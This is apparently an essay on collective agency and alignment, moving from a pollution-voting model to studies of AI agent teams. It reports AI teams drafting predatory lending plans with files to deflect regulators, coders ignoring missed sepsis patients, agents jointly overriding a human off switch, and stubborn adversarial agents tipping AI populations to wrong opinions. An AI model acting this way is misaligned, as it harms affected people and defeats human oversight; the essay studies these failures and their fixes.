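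Suppose North has three citizens: Ana, Ben and Cleo. Their gains from pollution, *a*, are 2, 4 and 6, and each has *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5. Adding their utility functions gives *A* = 12, *B* = 3 and *D* = 1.5, so under VCG North behaves exactly like the country above. If South emits 1, Ana wants North to emit 1/3, Ben wants 1 and Cleo wants 5/3. The median is 1, the same level North emits under VCG. Under a random dictator, each of the three levels is equally likely.

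If a tax then lowers Cleo's *a* from 6 to 4.5, North's emissions under VCG fall to about 0.81, because the sum of the citizens' gains is lower. Under median voting, emissions stay at 1 because Ben is still the median voter.

The researchers reduced citizens' gains from pollution by various amounts, as taxes or advocacy might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of these changes to convert each set into a value of *A*/*B* for each country, then tested the resulting predictions on 500 new sets. The baseline prediction was no change from the levels without taxes. Errors are averages, summed over the five countries.

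| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Treating countries as agents worked very well under VCG and nearly as well under median voting, but under a random dictator it was worse than ignoring the taxes.

### Is the score a degree of agency?

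The scores of 95% for the VCG country and 88.6% for the median-voting country depend partly on the neural network's accuracy, so they can't be read as how much of an agent each country is. Under VCG, the single-agent model is exactly right, because adding up utility functions of this form gives another one of the same form. The VCG country scores below 100% only because the network's estimates are imperfect, and a better network would raise the score without any change in the country.

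The score also depends on which interventions the researchers tried. The taxes within a country came from a common distribution, so they tended to lower everyone's gains together, which probably made median voting look more like the choice of a single agent. If the taxes had been a tenth as strong, the baseline's error under median voting would have been roughly 0.125, and a model that still erred by 0.142 would have scored about −14% with the same citizens and voting rule.

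The family of utility functions is a more serious problem, because it can fit almost any outcome. Suppose that *D*/*B* is 0.5 in both North and South, and that they emit 3 and 1. These levels are an equilibrium if *A*/*B* is 10 in North and 6 in South, and suitable values exist for any other pair of levels. Since the neural network takes the taxes of all 1,000 citizens as input and can set *A*/*B* for every country, it could in principle learn to reproduce any voting rule that always turns the same taxes into the same pollution. Even a country that polluted more whenever its citizens wanted to pollute less could get a good score.

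The formal definition of a collective agent is stricter than this score because it requires interventions on each country to be translated separately. Under the definition, North's *A*/*B* would depend only on North's citizens, and the model would have to predict how North reacts when South changes. A score that enforced separate translation would be better evidence of agency.

The random dictator's bad result depends on leaving out who won the lottery. Once the lottery has picked Cleo, North acts on Cleo's utility function, which has the form the model assumes. An observer who knew the winner in each country could therefore predict pollution exactly. But Cleo would then be the agent, as with a committee whose chair decides everything. Perfect prediction by a single-agent model therefore does not show that the group is the agent.

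In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They use four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. For each condition, an observer must make a choice that the system doesn't settle. For example, a thermostat stuck at 20°C has a goal if "set the temperature to 20°C" counts as one. In North's case, the observer must decide whether the lottery is part of the country, which variables to include, which utility functions to allow, and which changes in pollution count as adapting.

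Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but suggest one could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains, which would make the choice less arbitrary, at least for a given purpose. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who use the same frame should measure the same speed. Similarly, if researchers state the variables, utility functions and interventions in advance, a score like 88.6% can be a fact about the country relative to those choices.

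Comparing scores from different methods is harder. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an individual system by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. A mouse choosing between left and right scores 0.19 if it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. In a grid-world experiment, enlarging the goal area lowered the score of perfect play with respect to that goal, because success by chance became more likely. On this measure, a group that pursued an easy goal perfectly could look less like an agent than one that pursued a hard goal badly.

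MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret their score as the amount of evidence for a goal. A low score may mean only that the researcher measured the wrong variables. The score can also be too high. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because its "goal" can be defined as simply performing those actions.

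Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits a system. One of their objections is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also describe two mice whose best moves depend on what each expects the other to do, and note that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The voting simulation avoids most of this difficulty because its utility functions are simple, but most companies and teams of AI agents would be much harder to model.

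### Serving the citizens and harming the world

Under VCG, a country serves its citizens in the sense that its pollution level maximizes their total utility, given what other countries do. But all countries can still end up worse off than if they had all polluted less. Let *B* = 1 for both countries in the example, so that *A* = 4 and *D* = 0.5. When each emits 1, each has a utility of 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. If both emitted 2/3, each would have about 1.33.

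Like a single river firm, North can't fix this alone. If it cut its emissions to 2/3, South would raise its own to about 1.11, and North's utility would fall to about 0.64. A single-agent model fits each country separately, but modelling the pair as one agent that maximizes their total utility would wrongly predict emissions of 2/3 each.

The harm is greater for people without a vote. An island that emits nothing but has the same *D* would lose 2 when total emissions are 2, but only about 0.89 if North and South emitted 2/3 each. North is then aligned with its citizens' total utility but misaligned with the island's interests. The conflict would remain even if North and South reached an agreement, because they would have no reason to count the island's losses.

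The phrase "its citizens" also hides differences within North. Ignoring VCG payments, Cleo has a utility of 3, Ben has 1 and Ana has −1. The country maximizes their total utility, but Ana might reasonably say that it is misaligned with her.

### When the group changes its members

In the simulation, citizens influence their country. Real countries also influence what their citizens want, for example through schooling and propaganda. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks we lack good mathematics for influence in this direction. In *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit 2024), he calls for a theory of agents composed of other agents, which would formalize the relation between a group and its members as game theory did for relations between rivals.

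Kulveit sets three requirements for such a theory. The group and its members should be the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory also applies to groups of groups. These objects should represent beliefs and goals. The theory should also be able to describe real situations, including those where a group gains agency at its members' expense. Theories of voting don't meet the first requirement because they usually start with agents and end with something else, such as a decision or a contract.

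In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit's main example of a bad relation between a group and its members is a cult. He says cult members approve of what they are doing, so their utility functions would look well aligned with the cult's. The problem seems to be that they have lost some of their own agency to the group. He contrasts this with a well-functioning family, whose members can do more because they belong to it.

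The pollution model shows why this matters for judging alignment. Suppose North and South each persuade their citizens that world pollution is harmless, which reduces *D* to 0. Each country now emits 2 and has a utility of 4 by its citizens' new preferences, up from 1. By their old preferences, the utility is −4. Someone who judged only by the citizens' current preferences would see a great improvement. Detecting the problem requires a standard that the country can't change, such as the citizens' health or their preferences before the campaign.

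Kulveit also worries about institutions that shift their cognitive work from people to AI systems. He suspects that states and companies treat people well partly because they need them, and he compares institutions that rely on AI to states funded by oil or diamonds, which depend less on their citizens. The interviewer mentions Norway and Australia as exceptions, and Kulveit replies that they may have had good institutions before they had resource wealth. On this view, a company could remain the same agent while its human members lost influence over it.

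Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a theory that meets part of Kulveit's demand. They represent every agent, part or whole, as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes. The higher the probability an agent gives an outcome, the higher its welfare if that outcome occurs. The whole's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of its members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

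Suppose two members each give a compromise plan a probability of 90%. One gives plan X 8% and plan Y 2%, and the other does the reverse. The geometric average gives the compromise about 92% and the other plans about 4% each. A member's welfare from a plan is the logarithm of the probability that member gives it, so it is negative. Expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360 for both members. With an ordinary average, the compromise would stay at 90% and X and Y would get 5% each. Both members' expected welfare would then fall to about −0.417.

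Lee and colleagues prove that whenever an ordinary average benefits some members, it makes at least one other member worse off. They explain that this average amounts to the random dictator rule, in which one member is picked at random to decide. With the geometric average, all members can gain, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. Even then, some combinations of members can't all gain, whatever their weights.

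This gives a clear sense in which belonging to a larger agent can be good for its parts. However, Lee and colleagues designed the theory for neural networks, and it equates what an agent predicts with what it favors. That is doubtful for people, since a doctor may expect a patient to die without wanting it. Cult members whose probabilities had come to match the group's would also count as losing nothing, so the theory wouldn't identify what is wrong in a cult.

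### One firm with conflicting verdicts

*A Phylogeny of Agents*, a 2025 post from the research group Equilibria Network, draws a stronger conclusion from frame-dependence. It claims that a hypothetical, fully automated firm made up of many AI systems can be aligned and misaligned at the same time, depending on what kind of agency we ascribe to it. An economist might find that the firm obeys market rules and serves its shareholders, and a decision theorist might find that its parts pursue their stated objectives perfectly. But a researcher on cooperation among AI systems might find that it contributes to a dangerous race with other firms, and a biologist might think it too fragile to survive a shock.

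Much of this disagreement is about whose interests count rather than about agency. The economist and the researcher on cooperation could accept the same model of the firm, just as one model of North showed both that it served its citizens and that it harmed the island. Fragility is a separate issue, because a firm may collapse through bad planning while trying to do exactly what people want.

Whether a group is aligned does sometimes depend on the model of agency. Suppose the automated firm filters its waste and an inspector checks the river every month. One model gives the firm the goal of keeping the river clean, and another gives it the goal of passing inspections. Both predict the same behavior so far. If the standard is that the firm should try to protect the river, it is aligned under the first model and misaligned under the second.

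A commenter on the post objects that such frames exist only in the observer's mind, and that ants or AI systems will behave the same way whatever anyone imagines about them. The author replies that the frames survived in their fields because they help to predict behavior. Both points seem right, and together they suggest testing the firm by stopping the inspections without warning and seeing whether it still filters. The choice of model doesn't change what the firm does, but the models predict different outcomes for this test, so the result can count against one of them.

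### Verdicts on a partial agent

On the behavioural reading of alignment, a group's degree of agency does not affect how aligned it is. If the standard is that North should emit no more than 2/3, emissions of 1 violate it equally whether VCG, the median voter or a lottery produced them.

On the motivational reading they do matter, but a score of 60% for agency wouldn't make a country 60% misaligned, because how far a goal governs a group's behavior is separate from how much that goal conflicts with a standard. A disorganized group may have a terrible goal that it rarely acts on, and a very efficient one may have a goal that is only slightly wrong.

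How an imperfect score affects a verdict on the country's goals depends on why the score is imperfect. Under VCG, the remaining error came from the researchers' estimates. If we didn't know this, we would be uncertain whether the country was fully an agent, and so uncertain about the verdict. That uncertainty would come from our limited knowledge, and better measurement could remove it.

The inspected firm is also a case of uncertainty, as long as some test could distinguish its possible goals. The verdict would depend on the choice of model only if the models made the same predictions about every possible intervention, or if they differed in what they included in the group. The lottery is an example of the second case. If we include its result, North under a random dictator has a definite goal while Cleo rules. If we leave it out, no stable goal predicts what North does, and North is neither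 aligned nor misaligned on the motivational reading.

A verdict can also be partial because it holds only in some circumstances. With Ana, Ben and Cleo as voters, median voting and VCG lead to the same emissions when there is no tax and when a tax lowers all three citizens' gains equally. In those cases, it is reasonable to say that North pursues its citizens' total utility and that this goal conflicts with the island's interests. In other cases, that description can mislead. A regulator who believed it might tax only Cleo and expect North's emissions to fall to about 0.81, but under median voting they would stay at 1.

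## Teams of AI agents that act less ethically than one agent

The citizens in the pollution simulation were only utility functions, but Shen and colleagues studied groups of AI agents that write reports and code. They compared each group with a single agent built on the same model, which tests whether alignment carries over from the members to the group. They call a group an AI organization if its agents have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. The researchers set up these organizations, whereas the OpenAI agents of July 2026 organized without anyone asking them to.

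### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the twelve tasks take place in a consultancy. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. For each action, they wrote a client request that tempts the consultants towards similar misconduct. One client is a regional bank that wants higher loan profits, as in the Countrywide case. Other requests draw on Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, the drug company GSK's marketing of medicines for unapproved uses, and Seagate's sales of hard drives to Huawei without the required licences.

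The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns are all AI agents, and in every round they email the colleagues on their contact lists. A communications director writes the final proposal from the emails it receives. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and an instruction to simulate the consultants' discussion before it writes, so role-playing alone should not explain a difference between the single agent and the team.

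In the software team, a project manager divides the work into tickets for several coders. Each coder needs another coder's approval to finish a ticket, and the coders have no other way to communicate. One task is to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which the researchers gave fake news more views on average. The other is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Each task has a business goal and an ethical goal, and no program can fully meet both.

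The researchers scored the software by running it on new data and counting the fake articles or missed sepsis cases. For the consultancy, language models rated each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics rating has eight parts, adapted from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The constitution covers matters such as discrimination, privacy and personal security. Shen and colleagues define misalignment as departure from this constitution and don't claim to measure ethics more broadly.

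### How large the gap is

With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. One of the largest differences was on the loan task. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and keeping them refinancing their loans. It also planned a file of business justifications in case regulators asked questions.

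Single agents refuse more often than teams, and a refusal gets a nearly perfect ethics score and a very low business score. This explains only part of the gap in ethics scores. Over the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the 7-point ethics scale. With all refusals excluded, they still scored 2.27 points higher.

The AI judges might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organizations. The AI judges' ratings of the same proposals averaged 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists, so these ratings are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

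The gap depends heavily on the model. Replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed it in two settings and did not change it in the third.

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and organizations by the same amount, about 0.21. A company that tested only single agents would have seen a clear improvement and might have wrongly assumed that the gap between single agents and organizations had narrowed.

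OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between single agents and organizations. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics when working alone, which left its organizations less room to do worse. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their organizations were mostly ineffective. These models weren't trained on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published specification. They found differences in only some scenarios, such as 1.4 points in the loan task.

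Other experiments show that a group can behave better or worse than its model does alone. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models harmful tasks. When an agent could delegate to a second agent, four of the models fully completed the tasks more often, and the other two, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so less often.

More capable models do not reliably close the gap, and a team's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the software tasks with five Claude models, using teams of one project manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap. Its teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than it did alone, while for Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about 1 point. But in the news task Mythos Preview had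 the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

### How the ethical constraint disappears

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main mechanisms. One is that splitting a task also splits the reasoning about it. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those who only had to search the web or project revenues usually did their part without considering its purpose. A single agent saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics.

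In one run of the news task, one coder wrote documentation saying that the program would minimize misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that gave articles a *higher* priority the more likely they were to be misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The second coder may have thought the list was for fact-checkers, who would want to see the most suspicious articles first. Nobody compared the code with the documentation, just as a lender might never compare its fees with its borrowers' races if it keeps them in separate files.

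The other mechanism is that objections don't reach the final product. Some consultants emailed their colleagues about ethical problems, but the colleagues ignored the warnings and later stopped writing to the consultants who had sent them. The communications director therefore heard mostly from agents who were willing to do the work. Nobody had to intend this outcome. An agent trying to finish a revenue forecast has little reason to keep writing to an agent who sends objections, and if many agents stop writing to those who object, the proposal will contain fewer objections than the agents raised. With respect to the ethics of the proposal, this is an agentless optimization process inside the organization.

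Even agents that kept talking to each other tended to accommodate unethical proposals. When one consultant made such a proposal, others often added safeguards or legal caveats instead of rejecting it, so the unethical plan stayed in the final version. In the software team, one coder approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, although its own algorithm was more balanced. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes that somebody else is checking.

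### What closed the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this suggestion by changing the team's design. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Two other changes did better. In one, the project manager made a single coder the safety lead, who had to make the finished program safe and could edit anyone's files. In the other, the project manager wrote a document about the safety requirements and shared it with all the coders.

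The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, before and after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours.

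| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Gain after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears among runs where agents tested for, noticed and fixed problems equally often. The safety lead seems to work mainly by restoring these behaviours. The document doesn't increase testing, so it probably works by making each coder's decisions more cautious.

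This evidence is limited because the agents decided whether to test. Although the researchers chose each team's design at random, something else about a run might explain both the testing and the result. In the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance. All five models also come from one company. But the combination of lead and document was the most reliable arrangement in both software tasks. With Opus 4.1, a similar combination also worked best in the consultancy, where an independent ethics lead was enough to make a team act more ethically than the single agent.

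### Were the members aligned?

These results refute the composition of alignment only if the members were aligned, which is debatable. Shen and colleagues infer the members' alignment from how the same model behaves when it does the whole task alone, but inside the organization, the model may only have had to prepare a revenue forecast.

If we judge each member by its own assignment, most of them did nothing wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to one's assignment can be sensible, because an agent that rewrites other people's work without being asked can be dangerous too. By this standard, aligned members can form a misaligned team, as they did in the committee that released an unsafe product. But one could also say that an aligned coder who notices that a program overlooks dying patients should tell someone. By that standard, some members were misaligned in their roles,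 and the team's failure is less surprising.

Composition can still fail under the second standard, because a group whose members all behave well can act badly if the division of work keeps each of them from seeing the problem. In the run with the reversed ranking, the coder who wrote the documentation may never have seen the code, and so would have had nothing to report.

### A goal of its own, single-mindedness or lost information

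Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes two explanations for why a group of agents behaves worse than its members would alone. The group may make each member less aligned, or the group may itself be an agent that is less aligned than its members. Anderson mentions Shen and colleagues' result in connection with the second. But an organization can produce less ethical work than a single agent without having a goal of its own. It might pursue the client's goal more single-mindedly than one agent would, or lose information about what the client and the developer wanted it to avoid.

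The exclusion of objectors is the best evidence that the organization has its own goal, since firms with questionable goals also sideline their critics. But the emailing habits of individual agents explain the exclusion just as well, and other findings count against such a goal. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 almost eliminated the gap in the consultancy, and one coder with the right authority largely restored safety in several of the sepsis teams. An entrenched group goal should resist such changes. These findings aren't decisive, because a new chief executive can also reform a firm. Still, a team whose documentation and code contradict each other does not seem to have a settled goal.

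In the software tasks, the higher business scores are only weak evidence of single-mindedness, because failing at the ethical goal can produce a good business score by accident. Srinivasan and colleagues set the cost of treatment at $4,000, the cost of discharge at $500, and the budget at an average of $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. But a broken program that discharged everyone would cost only $500 per patient and get the highest possible business score. A high score could therefore come from a team that tried hard to save money or from one that built a bad detector.

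The 88% misinformation in the news task also looks more like an accident than a result of pursuing views. In Srinivasan and colleagues' version of the task, 72% of the 50 most viewed articles are misinformation, so a team selecting only for views would have had no reason to go much higher. If the test data were similar in Shen and colleagues' version, the program was selecting for misinformation itself, although nobody had asked it to.

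The consultancy is better evidence for single-mindedness. A proposal can't get a high business score by accident, because the judges look for specific, workable plans that address the client's problem. The agents designed the loan proposal to meet the client's target of 25% more profit and anticipated regulators' objections. This suggests that at least some agents knew about the ethical problem and treated it as a risk to manage, which lost information can't fully explain.

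Lost information also doesn't fully explain the sepsis results. Some agents saw that the program was missing patients and did nothing about it. In those cases a member of the team knew about the problem, but it was nobody's job to act on it. A shared safety document by itself helped only modestly, though it should have closed the gap if missing information were the only cause.

Information loss between agents can also amount to single-mindedness in the group as a whole. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for tasks passed from one agent to another, describes how the user's goal survives every handoff while the limits on how to pursue it weaken and finally disappear. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this *constraint drift* and distinguishes it from having a flawed or unintended goal. If a group loses limits more easily than goals, it will seem ruthless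 to an observer who sees only its output, even though none of its members has become ruthless.

Limits may be easier to lose because a project manager can assign work without mentioning them. The manager has to tell each coder what to build. But a rule that at most 5% of the recommended articles may be misinformation applies to the finished list rather than to any one coder's part, so the manager has to make a special effort to pass it on.

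### Experiments that would separate these explanations

A useful experiment would swap the goal and the limit, so that the project manager's main instruction is to catch as many sepsis cases as possible and the budget is only a restriction. If teams tend to neglect whatever they are given as a limit, they should now overspend. If they favour business goals, they should still miss patients. Shen and colleagues' tasks can't distinguish these explanations because they mostly present the business goal as the purpose of the work.

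Another experiment would give all the agents the client's full request, word for word, without changing their assignments. If the gap closed, lost information would be the likely cause. The safety document comes close to this, but it is also a new warning from the project manager, so it changes both how much emphasis safety gets and which agents know about it.

The researchers could test whether the organization has a goal of its own by changing what the client asks for. Halfway through the loan task, the bank could tell every consultant that it now wants fewer complaints from borrowers instead of higher profits. An organization that was only pursuing the assigned goal should switch to the new one. The case for a group goal would be much stronger if the organization kept looking for profitable borrowers even though all its members had read the message and could repeat it correctly, and if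 it tried new methods when the researchers removed the data on income and zip codes. The researchers would still have to rule out that a few influential agents were simply attached to their earlier work.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Aligned agents can also form a team that isn't aligned, even when no information is lost between them. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can be incorrigible together.

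They begin with a game for one agent, developed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Imagine an AI agent that controls an advertising campaign. It can launch the campaign at once and override the manager's off switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. The agent is unsure how much profit the campaign would make. The manager knows the profit *u* but sometimes chooses badly, and approves the campaign with probability

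*e*^(*u*/*β*) ÷ (*e*^(*u*/*β*) + 1)

where a higher *β* means a less rational manager. If *β* = 1, the manager approves a campaign that would gain 1 about 73% of the time, and one that would lose 1 about 27% of the time.

Waiting lets the manager stop a bad campaign, but the manager may also stop a good one. Suppose the agent's belief about the profit is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. With *σ* = *β* = 1, these limits are −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects a profit of 0.48 will wait, but one that expects 0.55 will launch.

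Suppose two agents control one campaign each. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's profit. If both run, the firm divides its budget between them, and the total profit is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, again with a standard deviation of 1. Each cell of the table gives the profit agent 1 expects, followed by the profit agent 2 expects.

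| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible alone, because if the other scraps its campaign, waiting gives an expected profit of 0.49 and launching gives 0.48. But if both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, since that gives 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 still does better by launching, which now gives −0.10, than by waiting, which would give −0.18. Both agents overriding the manager is the only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random.

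The reason is that an agent that waits while the other launches lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching removes that option. Agent 1 therefore considers the difference its campaign makes once agent 2 has launched, which is 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. It expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, which makes the limit for waiting only 0.16. So agent 1 is too confident about the difference to wait, though it wasn't too confident about its own campaign.

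If the profits of the two campaigns add up, agent 1 adds *u*₁ whatever agent 2 does. Corrigibility then composes, and Agrawal and colleagues extend this result to any number of agents. But it can fail if the profits interact even slightly. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone, but once the other agent launches, it expects to add 0.55, which is above 0.5, so it launches too.

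The argument assumes that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and have fixed beliefs that both of them know. Talking might help them agree to wait, but they might also mislead each other. The argument also depends on the manager making mistakes. A perfectly rational manager would always pick the best option left open, so waiting would never be worse than launching.

The definition of group corrigibility is also strict, because it requires waiting to be a best choice for every agent in every stable outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems must respond to a cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one system waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. Both waiting and both acting are stable, so the pair counts as incorrigible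 even if the systems always wait in practice. The advertising example is stronger because both agents waiting is not a stable outcome there.

The two advertising agents have no conflict of interest, because they receive the same profit and disagree only about how large it is likely to be. The pair also has no goal of resisting the manager. A single agent that controlled both campaigns and maximized the sum of the two expected profits would wait with both, because that gives 0.79 and launching both gives 0. Someone who treated the pair as one agent would therefore predict the opposite of what happens. Like the river firms, the agents reach an outcome that both expect to be worse than another they could have reached. A safety lead would not help unless it could stop the other agent from launching. Giving each campaign a separate budget might help, if it made total profit the sum of the two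 campaigns' profits.

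## AI populations that settle on bad opinions by conforming

The two advertising agents had fixed beliefs, but language models often change their answers when they see other agents' answers. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can trap a population in an opinion its members would not otherwise favour. Most of the populations had 50 agents running the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and chose which of two opinions to support. It had no memory, even of its own previous choice, and the prompt did not reward agreement.

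The researchers used nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "pizza" and "pasta". One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When Gemma 3 27B agents started out evenly divided on it, they consistently came to support self-identification. When only 30% supported self-identification at the start, some runs ended on each side. When only 10% did, almost every run ended with the opposite opinion. But the same model always came to favour renewable energy, however few agents supported it at first.

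### Two stable outcomes from one rule

De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on its peers. Let *m* be the share of agents who hold an opinion minus the share who hold the opposite one. The chance that an agent chooses the opinion is then close to

*P* = ½(1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1. A higher *β* means the agent follows the majority more closely, and *h* is the agent's own bias towards the opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

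Suppose a city asks a large population of agents whether to close a cracked bridge. Closing it is the right decision, and the agents lean slightly that way, with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. An agent whose peers are evenly divided chooses to close it 60% of the time.

| Share of peers who would close the bridge | Chance that an agent agrees |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 77% |
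| 80% | 94% |
| 100% | 99% |

If 60% of the agents want to close the bridge, the next agent to answer has a 77% chance of agreeing with them, so support grows until it reaches about 99%. If only 20% want to close it, the next agent has a 12% chance of agreeing, and support falls to between 3% and 4%. Both levels are stable because the chance of agreeing equals the share who already agree, and support returns to the same level after a small change. The chance and the share are also equal at about 40%, but that is a tipping point, where any small change grows.

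A strong enough bias removes the bad outcome. With *β* = 2, it disappears once *h* exceeds about 0.27, where an agent with evenly divided peers would choose to close the bridge about 74% of the time. If *β* is 1 or less, there is only one stable outcome at any *h*. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. When they tested the theory by starting populations with 95% of the agents on the wrong side, it correctly separated the pairs on which populations stayed there from those on which they recovered.

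### Getting in and getting out

Agents that never change their minds can also push a population past a tipping point. In the bridge example, suppose nearly all of the 50 ordinary agents want to close the bridge, and someone adds agents that always want it open. By De Marzo and colleagues' equations, 15 of these stubborn agents are enough to make the good outcome unstable. Removing them after the others have switched does not help, because by then support for closing is far below 40%.

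The bad outcome can be reversed, however. If someone adds six agents that always want to close the bridge, the population should tip back, and those six can then leave too. Six are enough because the ordinary agents' own bias now helps. Without intervention, the population rarely recovers, although in a small population a run of unlikely choices could eventually tip it back.

In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents on the gender question. On the energy question, even 225 changed it only while they were present. Thirty-five attackers is a lot for a population of 50, but for some opinion pairs the threshold was below 10%. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings the researchers tried, but some opinion pairs could trap a population under one wording and not under another. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani,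 2026) found that populations of another small model returned close to their original average behaviour once the adversaries left, even after thirty rounds of pressure.

### Would better models conform less?

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because larger models in the same family tended to follow the majority more closely. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), suggests the opposite. They had populations of 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs after reading the lyrics. In some populations, each agent could see how many recommendations every song already had. More capable models departed less from the choices they made without these counts, and the correlation between capability and departure was −0.85 when the most popular songs came first. Reasoning may explain some of the disagreement, since De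 Marzo and colleagues turned it off or kept it to a minimum, and most of the reasoning models in the song experiment herded less than the others.

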